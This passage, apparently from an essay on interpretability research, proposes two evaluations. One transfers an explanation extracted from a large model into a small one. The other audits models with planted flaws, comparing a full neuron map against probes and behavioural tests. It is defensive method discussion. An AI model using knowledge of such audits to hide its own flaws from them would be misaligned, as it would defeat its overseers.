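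The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue would accept either practical success or a nearly complete explanation. The discussion also led to a proposed experiment that combines the two. Researchers would find a task on which a large model greatly outperforms a small one, extract an explanation from the large model, and add it to the small one. If the small model then closed 80% of the gap, the explanation would have captured something the small model lacked. An explanation that scored well only because it captured basic grammar could not produce this result.

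An audit could compare a full map with targeted methods more directly. One team would have a labelled map of every neuron, and another would have probes, behavioural tests and freedom to investigate anything suspicious. Both would examine the same models, some with planted flaws and some without, under the same limits on time and computation. If Cammarata's argument is right, the map would help most with flaws that nobody had thought to look for. The comparison should also count the work of making the map, though a team could reuse the map for every later question about the same model.
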